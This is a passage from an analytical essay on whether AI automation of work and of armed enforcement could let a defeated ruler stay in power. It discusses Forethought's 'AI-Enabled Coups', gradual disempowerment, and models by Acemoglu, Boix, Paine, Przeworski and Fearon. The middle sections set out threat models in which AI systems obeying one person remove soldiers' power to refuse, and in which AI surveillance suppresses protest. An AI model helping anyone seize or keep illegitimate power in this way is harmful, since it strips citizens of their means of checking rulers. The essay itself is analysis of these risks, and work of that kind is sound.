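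In the same chapter, Drago and Laine consider the hope that AI will make everyone so rich that none of this matters. They accept that abundance would reduce the harm, but doubt that it would end competition or greed. They think people should worry about any arrangement that leaves them without power, even a comfortable one.

Drago first put the chance of AGI within 1 to 20 years at more than 90 per cent, and expected the outcome to be fixed one to five years after AI overtook people at most work. In the later essays, the predicted change is more gradual, with robotics as the main bottleneck. A slower change would give voters more time to respond, which matters because almost everything the argument's proponents hope for has to happen while people still have some leverage.

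### Is the vote a source of power or a symptom of it?

Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud are less hopeful about voting. In a Hindustan Times essay, they argue that "suffrage has been less a source of political power than a symptom of it". Groups won democratic rights, they write, because they had economic influence, because the state wanted them to fight, or because they took those rights in a revolution. Lobbying, protest and strikes draw on the same economic power as the vote, and mass automation would erode them all together.

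A North Korean farmer has almost no power over the state but is still useful to it, so the state has to keep him fed. General automation would remove even that need, because the state could do without his work. Saudi Arabia provides its citizens with much more, including health care, education and subsidies, but they too have little political power. A universal basic income funded by AI profits could put the citizens of rich democracies in a similar position, well provided for but unable to enforce any demands.

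Douglas and Duvenaud's history is close to the one that Acemoglu, Robinson and von Knebel tell. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* adds detail to this history, suggesting that industry made it easier for workers to form unions and strike by gathering large numbers of them in cities, inside organisations that the economy depended on. The essay offers this, together with the state's need for taxes and soldiers, as a hypothesis and notes that scholars have no single accepted theory of which development caused democracy.

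Even if the history is right, it doesn't follow that people would lose the vote, or that losing candidates would ignore the result, once the leverage had gone. What keeps an institution going may differ from what created it, as with the clubs and parties that grew up after Britain's second Reform Act. Retired people are another example. Most of them can't strike and no army wants them, yet they keep the vote and politicians court them. Douglas and Duvenaud could reply that pensioners live in societies that still depend on everyone else, including the pensioners' own children, so nobody can take away their vote without threatening the whole arrangement. Both readings fit everything that has happened so far, and their predictions would differ only in a country where hardly anyone was needed.

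Douglas and Duvenaud allow for some exceptions. Norway already had mature democratic norms when it found oil, and it used the money for the public good. Democracies also host enough of the leading AI companies that they might coordinate to avoid the worst outcomes. If democratic norms can outlast the leverage of workers and taxpayers that produced them by decades, as they have in Norway, then those norms also have effects of their own.

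Duvenaud gives a slightly different reason in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He says Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and in particular because freedom, private property and self-determination were the best recipe for growth. This explanation doesn't depend on workers being able to threaten anyone. Free societies did better than unfree ones, and automation could remove that advantage even if no strike had failed.

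Von Knebel collects the evidence that democracies have an advantage over other states. He cites an estimate that becoming a democracy raises income per head by about 20 per cent, and research finding that democracies win a disproportionate share of their wars, possibly because they choose them more carefully. Other studies dispute whether democracies are more innovative. He also points out a weakness in the idea that employers supported democracy because they wanted educated workers. Schooling takes decades to pay off and its gains spread across the whole economy, so an individual factory owner had little reason to care.

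The same weakness is more serious when the argument is applied to a defeated president. His country may grow faster over the next 20 years if he leaves, but he won't get the benefit, and he has to decide this week. The growth argument may explain why democracies are common among successful states. But it can explain why a particular loser leaves only if other people can punish him for damaging the country's prospects, and those people would need some leverage of their own.

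### A state that gradually needs its citizens less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most systematic account of how the dependence might end. Duvenaud is a co-author, so the paper and the newspaper essay state one view and shouldn't count as independent support for each other. The paper makes the same central argument about the economy, culture and the state. These systems serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, and partly because the systems can't work without human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence has mattered more than deliberate steering, and say it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

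People supply the state with money, force and judgement. Governments now rely largely on taxes from their citizens, so they have a reason to encourage education, innovation and skilled work. If AI systems came to produce most of the income, governments would have more reason to look after those systems and the companies that profit from them. The security forces come from the population and can refuse orders (see the next section). Officials and judges apply the law with some discretion. AI could draft and interpret laws in their place, and the law might become too complicated for ordinary people to use against the state.

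Automation could end people's leverage without anyone planning it. Governments that kept humans in every post might fall behind their rivals militarily and economically. Machines would be cheaper than officials in the long run and could work without a break. They would also appeal to a nervous ruler, because an AI system he controls doesn't take bribes or build its own following. Each step could look like an ordinary improvement, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services.

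The changes would also reinforce one another. Voters might try to protect their place in the economy through regulation, but companies that profit from replacing people would have more and more money to spend on influencing regulators and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues think that elections might continue but matter less. Politicians would still make decisions in public, but they would rely on AI systems to tell them what to legislate, how to word it and what the existing law was. A defeated president could still hand over on the appointed day to a successor who then relied on the same systems. Their paper therefore doesn't predict that losers will refuse to leave office. Peaceful transfers of power could continue while the choice between candidates stopped making much difference, and counting handovers alone would not reveal the change.

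The argument about money is easier to test than the one about judgement, because some states already live on income that doesn't come from their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues rely heavily on these rentier states, as does nearly everyone else in this debate. *Position* (2026) proposes that governments pass a tax on the use of AI before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. But the oil states differ more than the analogy suggests. *Position* describes most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, whereas Drago and Laine cite Oman for one of the world's fastest falls in child mortality. A state that doesn't need its people's money may still spend a good deal on them, but that doesn't settle whether it would let them vote it out.

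### Boix and Acemoglu on what would have to go wrong

Carles Boix considered the same technology before any of these essays appeared, in his 2019 book *Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads*, and reached a more conditional view. In his own summary, published under the same title, Boix (2022) finds little support for the idea that the computer revolution will automatically endanger democracy.

His history traces which workers capital has needed. Manchester's early factories used unskilled labour, wages were low, and full democracy was out of the question. Detroit's assembly lines needed semi-skilled and skilled workers, whose wages rose and whose incomes became more equal, and universal suffrage followed. Silicon Valley firms want highly educated people and have much less need for others. As in his earlier theory, workers matter chiefly because their wages affect inequality, so replacing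 them endangers democracy only if it makes incomes very unequal and nothing offsets that.

Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, describes two possible futures. In "quasi-automation", which he thought more probable, AI replaces all workers except the very highly skilled. In full automation, nobody works, and the division is between those who own capital and those who don't. Inequality would rise under quasi-automation and could become extreme under full automation, especially if AI stayed expensive to build.

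He gives two reasons why rich democracies would probably survive anyway. The first is their income. Of the 69 times a democracy turned into a dictatorship between 1800 and 2007, half happened in countries with incomes below $2,500 per head and none in countries above $10,000. Rich people mind higher taxes less than poorer people do, and hardly anyone in a rich country is desperate enough to support a revolution or coup. The second reason is that elections can correct the problem. Politicians who fear defeat will retrain workers, redistribute income or even block a technology, as long as the shock isn't too large or too abrupt.

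The record on income is impressive, but every country in it got rich with its workers' help. Drago and Laine describe a country that would be rich without its workers' help, and no such democracy existed between 1800 and 2007. Boix addresses a related objection, that high income may only have stood in for low inequality. He cites research on sovereign countries since 1900 that finds a high level of development cancels the harm inequality does to democracy. This addresses the worry about unequal incomes but not the one about leverage, because workers in even the most unequal of those countries could stop working.

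The correction through elections has a similar limit. It requires politicians who fear losing because they expect to have to leave office if they do. Boix's explanation of how a working democracy would cope with automation therefore assumes the peaceful turnover that the other writers expect automation to undermine. He does see a danger in campaign money. The richest 0.01 per cent of American households gave 10 to 15 per cent of campaign contributions until the early 1990s and 40 per cent in 2012. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, likewise expect AI-driven inequality to damage democracy through elite influence and public discontent.

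He is gloomier about poorer countries. Factories moved there for cheap labour and could return to rich countries once robots did the work. Poorer democracies would then face more inequality with less money to soften it, and dictatorships would have even less reason to open up.

In GovAI's *Carles Boix and Sir Tim Besley on Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads*, the transcript of a talk about the book, Boix declines to forecast and says one can only work through scenarios. He also reports that democratic breakdowns hadn't become more frequent up to 2015, the last year for which he had reliable data. More recent figures look worse. Von Knebel cites a count of 42 countries becoming more autocratic in 2023. Neither finding is much evidence about the effects of AI, because it had replaced few workers anywhere by then.

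In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, Acemoglu has since said he doesn't think a liberal democracy could last if 50, 60 or 70 per cent of people became jobless and felt dispensable. He focuses there on how citizens would feel, and talks about hope, dignity and the shared prosperity that used to hold liberal democracy together. In his model, workers' feelings stay the same, but the elite may no longer have to care about them. The two dangers call for different remedies, because generous payments might restore some hope but wouldn't give anyone back the power to stop work.

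He doesn't present mass joblessness as a forecast. He wants governments to encourage AI that makes workers more productive, partly by changing tax rules, and he says he refuses to give up hope.

### How far away replacement is

Drago and Laine propose a test for their theory. They say the curse is taking hold when the revenue of ordinary states starts to look like that of resource states. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average state's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago gives 6.5 per cent for the United States. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia 75 per cent. The average corporate share in the OECD would have to grow to more than two and a half times its 2022 level to match Norway's oil share.

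Governments still depend heavily on taxing workers. Personal income tax and social security contributions together bring in roughly half of all tax revenue in the OECD countries. The share that comes from wages is a little lower, because some of this tax falls on dividends and other income from property. But much of the remaining revenue comes from taxes on purchases, which most people pay out of their wages. If AI replaced nearly all workers and nobody paid them an income instead, governments would lose most of their present tax base, though no loss on that scale has begun.

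The test has a flaw, however. Norway is past the threshold, yet its governments still leave office when they lose elections. A high share of revenue from outside the wage bill shows only that rulers face a temptation to stay after losing.

Taxpayers also have limited leverage of their own. Where employers deduct income tax from wages, employees can refuse to pay it only by stopping work. Most people's leverage as taxpayers therefore depends largely on their leverage as workers, and they would lose both at the same time if automation replaced their labor.

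A broader measure is the share of national income that goes to labour. Kulveit and colleagues describe the American share as remarkably stable, at around 60 per cent for over a century. Boix cites estimates that it fell from about 64 per cent after the Second World War to 58 per cent from the mid-1980s, and that labour's share across 59 countries fell by 5 percentage points between 1975 and 2013. In industries that spend heavily on research, it fell from 80 to 60 per cent. The decline looks real, but it is slow and began long before modern AI.

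In Acemoglu's model, labour's share of income is 1 − I when workers earn ordinary market wages, so a share of 60 per cent corresponds to the first row of the table, where the elite still pays. The elite would stop paying when labour's share had fallen to about a third. The United States lost six percentage points in the decades that Boix describes and would have to lose about 25 more to reach that level. This gives only a rough sense of how far away that point is, because the other numbers in the example are invented.

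Employment has moved even less. In an interview with Lichtenberg in August 2026, Acemoglu said that he saw little evidence of wide adoption of AI outside coding, and that employment in customer service and manufacturing had barely changed in recent years. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson expects much larger effects from AI than Acemoglu does. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), he, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records to show that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had declined relative to that of other workers. Employment of more experienced people in the same occupations stayed stable or grew. Both economists describe a labour market that is nowhere near the mass joblessness in Acemoglu's warning. Employers who stop hiring beginners may later do without experienced workers too, but the decline could also remain limited to one generation.

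Older changes in the labour market suggest that workers in a democracy can lose much of their leverage without peaceful turnover ending. Manufacturing fell from more than a fifth of European employment in 1970 to less than a tenth in the mid-2010s. Union membership in the United States fell from a third of workers after the Second World War to about 10 per cent. Over the same period, the rich democracies in Boix's data kept holding elections that governments could lose. But people who left the factories mostly found other work, so the economy still needed them.

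Employment figures may also miss the most important change, which is in how much a company can produce without its workers. A company may keep all its staff while acquiring AI systems that could cover for them in an emergency. In the model, this would raise δ, the output that remains when workers stop cooperating, without changing the share of automated tasks. A small increase is enough to make refusing to pay the better choice for the elite. At 40 per cent automation, the elite gets 0.32 by paying, but 0.33 by refusing if δ doubles from 0.05 to 0.1. The statistics on employment, wages and tax would all look normal until the first serious strike.

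## The argument that machine enforcers end the power to refuse

A ruler who can keep the economy running through a strike still needs someone to guard the parliament and clear the streets. Milošević had an army and a police force for this, but they stayed out of the way when he needed them most. Some people who worry about AI and democracy are most concerned about losing this kind of refusal, because a ruler with machines to do the same work might never face it.

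### Why rulers fear their own guards

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, a problem that political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. Rulers often respond by making a coup harder to organise. They promote loyal officers over able ones, or set up rival forces to watch each other, but this also makes the army less effective against anyone else. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum essay about military technology and democracy, mentions another old method, recruiting police from a different ethnic group so that they feel less sympathy for the people they control.

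The dilemma may be less severe than it looks. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that a grave threat can make an army more loyal, because officers who overthrow a ruler during a war must then fight the enemy themselves.

The political scientist Jack Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022) that an army can be disloyal by declining to stop an uprising, as well as by staging a coup. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so their officers may have little reason to take risks for the old ruler, even if they would never plot against him.

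Suppose a general's position is worth 10 to him under the present ruler and 8 under a successor who would keep the army. Firing on a crowd to save the ruler would reduce the 10 to 7, because his troops might mutiny and a court might later try him, so he does better by standing aside. A coup might bring him 12, but if it has only an even chance of success and failure means prison, which is worth 0 to him, attempting it is worth just 6. He would therefore neither defend the ruler nor try to overthrow him.

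The general's choice changes if the opposition intends to dissolve the army and jail its officers. Living under a successor is then worth perhaps 1 to him, so he fights for the ruler. Paine concludes that only radical movements, which threaten everyone at the top of the regime, make a competent army loyal.

Paine's theory is about dictators, but it suggests that an elected president who has lost is in an even weaker position. The party that beat him seldom wants to dissolve the army, so the officers lose little by letting it take office. General Pavković is an example if, as Dimitrijević thinks, he was trying to secure a place in the next regime.

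A machine has no career to protect under the next government. If a ruler could rely on machines to follow his orders, he would have a competent guard with no reason of its own to overthrow him or stand aside.

### From many people to one order

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest version of this argument. The paper covers seizures of power by company executives and military officers as well as heads of state. Applied to a ruler who has lost an election, its reasoning runs as follows:

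1. He can stay in office only if many people carry out his orders.
2. Any of them may refuse, and he can't be sure beforehand who will.
3. AI systems could come to do these people's jobs, and the systems could be built to obey one person.
4. One person's order would then be enough.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A general who wanted to keep a defeated president in office would have to persuade people who each expected the others to refuse. Machines that obeyed only the president would remove the need to persuade anyone.

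The president also has an advantage over other plotters because he already holds office. Many heads of state formally command the armed forces, so a request that military AI systems obey them would sound proper at any time before the election.

The more people a ruler needs to stay in office, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse. Suppose he needs fifty commanders to obey, and each is 95 per cent likely to do so, whatever the others do. The chance that all fifty obey is about 8 per cent. If machines reduce the number of commanders he needs to five, the chance that all obey rises to about 77 per cent. In the earlier example, a loser left office when his chance of success was below 40 per cent, so this ruler would leave if he needed fifty commanders and stay if he needed five.

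The calculation is crude because real refusals depend on one another. If the fifty commanders would either all obey or all refuse, the ruler's chance would be 95 per cent with or without the machines. Replacing people with machines helps him most when those people would decide independently.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also worries about too few "fingers on the button", which would let a handful of people operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He raises this in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Two months later, Business Today (2026) reported that he had contrasted soldiers, who can refuse unlawful commands, with a force of 10 million drones under a single leader.

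Amodei doesn't want democracies to renounce these weapons altogether, because he thinks they may need them against autocracies. But he considers it always illegitimate for a country to use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against its own people. Critics, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, accuse Anthropic of exaggerating the risks to get rules that would hurt its competitors. The company also has a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million, so some of its interests conflict. The argument about soldiers doesn't depend on Amodei's motives, and Forethought had already published it in 2025.

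### Whose orders would the machines obey?

The third premise combines a claim about what AI will be able to do with a claim about whom it will obey. AI systems could become good enough to replace soldiers and still refuse to obey a defeated president, if their makers trained them to follow the law.

Forethought accepts that armies and governments would be under pressure to insist on this. But a head of state has legitimate authority, and it is hard to specify in advance when a machine should stop obeying him. In one of the paper's scenarios, an army buys robots in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival power. The robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but the training doesn't make clear which comes first. By McMahon and Slantchev's argument, such a crisis may also make human soldiers more loyal, which could further weaken the check on a ruler.

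Belgrade would have been a hard case even for a machine designed to put the law first. On 5 October 2000, while the crowd was taking the parliament, the chief justice was saying that Milošević could serve out his term. A machine that followed the constitutional court's reading of the law would have treated him as the lawful president that day. It might still have refused to fire on the crowd if its makers had ruled that out, but it would have had no legal reason to stop taking his orders. The human commanders who stopped obeying him did so without waiting for a court ruling.

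Human disobedience doesn't always help democracy, however. The soldiers who carried out the coups in Argentina and Chile were disobeying elected governments, and machines that reliably obeyed lawful orders would have protected those governments. The effect of replacing soldiers therefore depends a great deal on the country. Obedient machines could make elected government safer where generals are the main danger, but where the army has long stayed out of politics, the president is the person most likely to misuse the machines.

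### Finding the protesters

Surveillance can weaken citizens before machines replace any police officers. Acemoglu's *Harms of AI* contains a model of this, separate from the one about workers who withdraw their cooperation.

In the model, an elite chooses a policy, p. Citizens would like p to be 0, and the elite would like it to be higher. The worse the policy is for citizens, the more they want to protest, but protesting also costs each of them something, c, which varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the population. The state can identify at most a share ψ of the population, and everyone it identifies at a protest suffers a punishment, Γ. If a share q of citizens protest, each runs a risk of ψ/q of being caught, or is certain to be caught when q is smaller than ψ. In its simplest form, the model has a citizen protest when

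p > c + Γ × min(ψ/q, 1).

Larger protests are more likely to force the elite to give way and set p at 0. Suppose that the chance of this is equal to q, that Γ is 0.3, and that the elite's ideal policy is 1. The elite then does best as follows:

| Share of the population the state can identify | Policy the elite announces | Share who protest | Average policy after protests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
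| 10% | 0.35 | 5% | 0.33 |
| 35% or more | 0.65 | 35% | 0.42 |

When the state can identify 35 per cent of the population, it catches everyone who turns out. A policy of 0.5 would then bring out only 20 per cent of citizens instead of half, so the elite can safely choose a policy that is worse for citizens.

In the middle row, the elite announces a milder policy than it would without surveillance. When the state can identify only a tenth of the population, protesters are safer in a large crowd. A policy slightly worse than 0.35 would make turnout jump from about 5 to about 17 per cent, so the elite stops just short of that point. Although the policy is milder, the elite nearly always gets its way, so citizens do worse on average than they would without surveillance.

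Acemoglu concludes that better detection makes turnout respond less to bad policy, and that the elite therefore withdraws concessions. His formula for this response appears to contain a sign error. When the crowd is larger than the state can identify, his condition for protesting implies that better detection lowers turnout but makes it more responsive to policy, because each additional protester reduces the risk to the others. A weaker version of his conclusion still holds. Better detection never increases the number who protest against a given policy, so on average it can only move the outcome towards what the elite wants. But the elite does not always announce a harsher policy, as the middle row shows.

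The model assumes that the state punishes every protester it identifies, but in a country with human police, officers have to make the arrests. If they are unwilling to make them, cameras alone may achieve less than the model suggests.

### How many enforcers a ruler has to replace

A ruler might not have to automate his whole army. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. A defeated president might need machines only to frighten the people who still serve him.

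Officers deciding whether to refuse an order are in much the same position as Acemoglu's protesters. Suppose a force has 100 units, each led by a human commander who will refuse to clear the streets only if he thinks his chance of arrest is below 50%. The ruler then replaces some units with machines, and each machine unit can arrest one commander.

With ten machine units, a commander who refuses alone is sure to be arrested. If more than twenty refuse together, each has less than an even chance of arrest, and the others can safely join them. Whether the commanders generally obey or generally refuse, none gains by switching alone, so the outcome depends on what they expect of one another. Serbian police commanders went from obedience to refusal within about a week.

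Once the ruler has replaced 34 of his 100 units with machines, refusal is no longer self-enforcing. Even if all 66 remaining commanders refused at once, each would face a slightly more than even chance of arrest, so they all obey. If the commanders would accept a risk of up to 80 per cent, he would have to replace 45 units.

The example favors the ruler by assuming that the machines are free to arrest commanders while a crowd is filling the capital, but the strike at Kolubara helped the opposition because the police could not be everywhere. The 66 commanders also have weapons and might fight instead of waiting for arrest. Refusal often consists of doing very little, as it did in Serbia, so the machines would have to distinguish a unit stuck in traffic from one that had decided not to arrive.

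Partial replacement could still make refusal much rarer, but the people who remain could refuse if enough of them acted together, and they would probably foresee the danger of being replaced themselves. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that a ruler who had taken power with human helpers could later replace even the most loyal of them. Generals who foresee this have a reason to refuse while they still command most of the force. The ruler can promise to keep them on, but he then faces the commitment problem, because they can't be sure he will keep his promise once he no longer needs them.

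If machines replace all human enforcers, nobody is left to refuse orders, and what the machines do depends on how far the ruler is willing to go. People replying to *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* disagree about what this would change. One argues that robots are no better than riflemen at making a population accept a government, and that no number of robots could secure a country's mines against truly hostile people unless the ruler were prepared to kill or drive out nearly everyone. Another answers that a ruler might need only the mines and the robots, not the population's acceptance.

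Both could be right about different countries. A president who wants to govern a working economy can't kill the people who run it, however obedient his machines are. Hundreds of police at Kolubara could perhaps have cleared the mine, but they couldn't have dug the coal. Only a ruler whose economy ran without workers would escape this limit, so the most extreme form of the argument depends on automating work as well as force.

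But a defeated president may not need to go that far. If machine enforcers raised his chance of success to 90 per cent in the earlier example, strikers would have to cut the value of office from 100 to about 44 before he preferred to leave. Workers would still have some leverage, but they would have to do far more damage, including to themselves, than when the police might refuse.

### What machines could do by 2026

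Forethought's argument is about AI well beyond today's, able to outperform the best human experts at planning, weapons development and other skills that matter for seizing power, and to control robots that can replace soldiers entirely. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote in April 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI plausible within five or ten years.

In early 2026, Amodei explained why he would not let the American military use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, without restrictions. He told an interviewer that current AI was "nowhere near reliable enough to make fully autonomous weapons" (WBUR, 2026). A transcript of the interview on Cockatoo shows that he meant weapons that fire without any human involvement, not the partially autonomous ones already used in Ukraine. He was speaking about the models of that time, and AI has improved quickly since. His refusal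 also showed that the companies that supply a military can refuse its demands, as soldiers can.

The number of people needed for each weapon has already fallen far. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, wrote in March that single operators were running hundreds of drones coordinated by AI. If one person could manage 200 to 1,000 drones, the 10 million in Amodei's warning would need 10,000 to 50,000 operators, not counting the people who repaired, armed or transported them. That is few people for a force of that size, but far more than had to refuse in Belgrade.

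Robots that could patrol a street or hold a building are further off. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. That would greatly reduce what Acemoglu and Robinson call the cost of repression, but only if the robots could do the work, which Forethought says will take significant technical progress.

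Software still does only part of the work of policing. American immigration officers, for example, use software from the company Palantir to track down migrants, according to The Decoder. Officers still have to go to the address and make the arrest. The software makes each willing officer more effective, so a ruler may need fewer of them, but it doesn't make an unwilling officer carry out an arrest.

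Some governments also want AI to do the work of officials. The United Arab Emirates plans to use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The plan may show how much of an official's job a machine can do, but not how a defeated president would use such machines, because the country's rulers don't face elections that could remove them. In a country with competitive elections, the danger would depend on which officials the agents replaced. Software that issues permits takes little leverage from citizens, but software that counted votes would take more because it would replace people like those on Serbia's counting boards.

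In 2026, a president in Milošević's position could watch the roads into the capital from the air and identify many more of the people on them than Milošević could. But to stop them, he would still have to order soldiers and police officers to act, and they could decide not to answer the telephone, as Pavković did.

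## Theories in which losers leave for other reasons

Most defeated rulers concede and start planning for the next election without checking whether the army would obey them. Several theories explain this without relying on strikes or on police refusing orders. If one of these theories is right, and does not itself depend on someone's power to hurt the ruler, peaceful turnover might survive even if machines replaced workers, soldiers and police.

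### The prospect of winning next time

Adam Przeworski argues that losers leave because they expect another turn in power. In the 1999 essay *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, he imagines a country that picks its government by tossing a coin. Citizens have no say, so the ruler has no electoral reason to treat them well. The side that loses the toss may still accept the result if it has a fair chance of winning later tosses and fighting would do it serious harm. The winner has reason to toss the coin again when his term ends, because the other side might otherwise fight.

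The political scientist James Fearon turns this reasoning into a formula in *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2006), slightly adapted here to start at the moment of defeat. Suppose office is worth 100 per term, and a party values each term at 80 per cent of the one before and has an even chance of winning each later election. If it leaves, it gets nothing this term and expects 50 from each term after that, which is worth 200 today. Holding office for good would be worth 500. But if fighting to stay destroys 40 per cent of that value and succeeds half the time, fighting is worth 150, which is less than 200, so the party leaves.

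Let p be the chance of winning each later election, q the chance that force succeeds, α the share that fighting destroys and δ the weight the party puts on the next term. The loser leaves when

δp > (1 − α)q.

| Chance of winning each later election | Chance that force succeeds | Share destroyed by fighting | Value of leaving | Value of fighting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 200 | 150 | Leave |
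| 25% | 50% | 40% | 100 | 150 | Fight |
| 50% | 90% | 40% | 200 | 270 | Fight |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 200 | 405 | Fight |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 200 | 90 | Leave |

The second row describes a party that expects to lose most elections from now on. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* (2023) applies this worry to the United States. If one party claims that an election was fraudulent, the other party's leaders may conclude that they would never win again once their rivals returned to power. They then become less willing to follow the rules, which confirms the first party's suspicions.

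Some of the evidence fits the theory that losers accept defeat because they may win later. In data from the 1990s that Przeworski cites, democracies were more likely to fall when one party held over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature. They were most stable when the head of government changed more often than once every five years but less often than once every two. Rivals of a dominant party have little chance of winning later, but the party can also rewrite the rules without their help, so the pattern doesn't show which of these makes democracies fall.

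Przeworski's theory is harder to apply to presidents. Most of them leave because of term limits, and a president who can never run again has no future election to win. His party does, so the theory works for him only if the party can make him leave. If the party exists mainly to serve him, he may have neither the hope of winning again nor pressure from his party as a reason to leave.

Citizens' leverage affects the formula indirectly, through two of its terms. Strikes make fighting more destructive, and enforcers who might refuse orders make fighting less likely to succeed. The fourth row of the table shows what could happen if machines removed both obstacles. Even a party certain to win every later election would then fight, because leaving would be worth only 400.

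Machines also give the loser less reason to expect another turn in power. If they obey whoever holds office, a loser who leaves hands them to a rival, who may never hold another fair election. A loser who saw only a one-in-four chance that elections would continue would value leaving at 50 instead of 200. Przeworski's account can still hold when workers and soldiers have lost their leverage, but only if something else makes force a poor bet for both parties. In the last row, for example, neither party can count on the machines.

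Limits on what the winner can take might make losers more willing to leave. If the ruling party got 60 each term and the opposition 40, leaving would be worth 240. But in Przeworski's account, the winner respects such a limit because the loser could otherwise rebel, so the limit depends on the same balance of force.

### What a vote count tells the loser

Choosing rulers by coin toss would do everything described so far, but Przeworski argues that voting adds something because it is a way of "flexing muscles". If all men are equally strong, or equally armed, the side with more votes would probably win a war, so the losers can spare themselves the fighting. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet likewise thought that societies had adopted majority rule for the sake of peace, by giving authority to the side that already had the force.

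Przeworski acknowledges that votes no longer show who would win a fight once the ability to wage war becomes "professionalized and technical". This already applied to armies with tanks and aircraft, and AI enforcement would be an extreme case. Yet peaceful turnovers became more common in the age of professional armies, so the main reason modern losers leave can't be that the vote shows which side has more potential fighters.

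Rulers may still have learned something from a vote about their professional soldiers and police officers. These people have relatives and opinions, and a heavy defeat suggests that many of them voted against the ruler too. Machines have no such sympathies, so a ruler could not predict from a vote count how they would behave.

Przeworski adds that votes also carry information about people's passions, values and interests. They show who would mutiny and over what. Dictators have to learn this from their secret police. Automation wouldn't change what votes show, since people would still have grievances and could still vote. But a ruler who could ignore a mutiny would have less use for the warning, and AI surveillance might provide it without an election.

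### Knowing when to resist together

Fearon doubts that elections are mainly a way of taking turns. If they were, he argues, the parties could do better by tossing a coin weighted to match their military strength. If the benefits can be divided, they could also share them under one permanent ruler. Przeworski answers that the parties can't foresee every issue when they make a bargain. A permanent ruler would decide the unforeseen ones in his own favour and use them to weaken his rivals until he no longer needed to keep the bargain.

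Fearon's own explanation builds on *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997), which treats the restraint of rulers as a coordination problem among citizens. In a simple example, a ruler takes 4 from one group and gives 1 of it to another. Each group loses 1 by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both resist. The second group gains by keeping quiet this year, but it could be the victim next year. Both are safer in the long run if each treats an attack on the other as an attack on itself. To do so, they need to agree beforehand on what counts as an attack, and a constitution can supply that agreement.

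A ruler who ignores an election defeat is a hard case for this theory, because nearly half the country may have voted for him. His supporters would have to resist him even though they wanted him to win, expecting the other side to resist its own candidate if he did the same.

In Fearon's model, each citizen sees how the ruler treats him but not how the ruler treats everyone else. Deposing the ruler takes a certain number of protesters. If small protests go unnoticed, nobody can tell whether enough others are angry, so everyone stays at home and the ruler keeps everything. A fixed election date solves part of the problem because all citizens can see when the ruler has cancelled the vote. The election result then combines what each of them knows about his performance.

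Elections also save citizens from pointless revolts. In a bad year, citizens can't tell whether the ruler stole public money or was merely unlucky. Without elections, they can keep him honest only by rebelling whenever times are bad. Elections let them vote him out instead and rebel only if he refuses to go.

For this part of the argument, Fearon treats the public as a single citizen. Suppose the ruler has 100 to spend each year, four years in five turn out well, and the public values a benefit next year at 90 per cent of the same benefit this year. The ruler will then spend at most 72 of the 100 on the public. If the public let a defeated ruler stay, it would get nothing from then on and would lose future benefits worth about 518. It would therefore rebel even if rebelling cost it 500.

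The ruler in this example has no later turn in office to expect. He leaves because the rebellion is certain to succeed, so he gets nothing whether he goes or stays. If the rebellion had even a one-in-ten chance of failing, he would do better to stay, unless the public could punish him for trying. Uncertainty would also affect whether the public rebels. When rebelling costs 100, it is worth attempting only if the chance of success is above about 19 per cent.

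AI enforcement would raise k, the number of people needed to remove the ruler. If k exceeded the whole population, everyone could still learn from an election exactly when to protest, but the protest would fail. Fearon's theory explains how people come to use their leverage at the same time, so it applies only if they have leverage.

The same is true of related theories. Little, Tucker and LaGatta (2013), in *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power*, treat elections purely as public news about the incumbent's popularity. In their model, a ruler may accept even a narrow defeat if the news is precise enough for citizens to coordinate on mass protest. Hadfield and Weingast, in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, base law on punishment by ordinary citizens, including "withdrawals of cooperation", which amount to leverage.

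Enforcers also need to coordinate. Dragu and Polborn (2013) argue that widely known human rights laws affect whether administrators expect one another to obey when a ruler orders them to violate those rights. An official can refuse more safely if he expects his colleagues to refuse too. Such laws help restrain a ruler only while he needs those officials.

Fearon's best evidence is the speed at which democracy spread after 1989. The share of countries that were democracies rose from about a third to almost half in four years, and 18 of the 31 transitions took place outside Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. It is unlikely that so many countries reached some critical level of income or equality at the same time, and he thinks it more plausible that people copied successful protests abroad. That favours his theory over explanations based on slow economic change, but it can't show what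 a well-coordinated crowd would achieve against machines instead of soldiers.

### Rivals inside the elite

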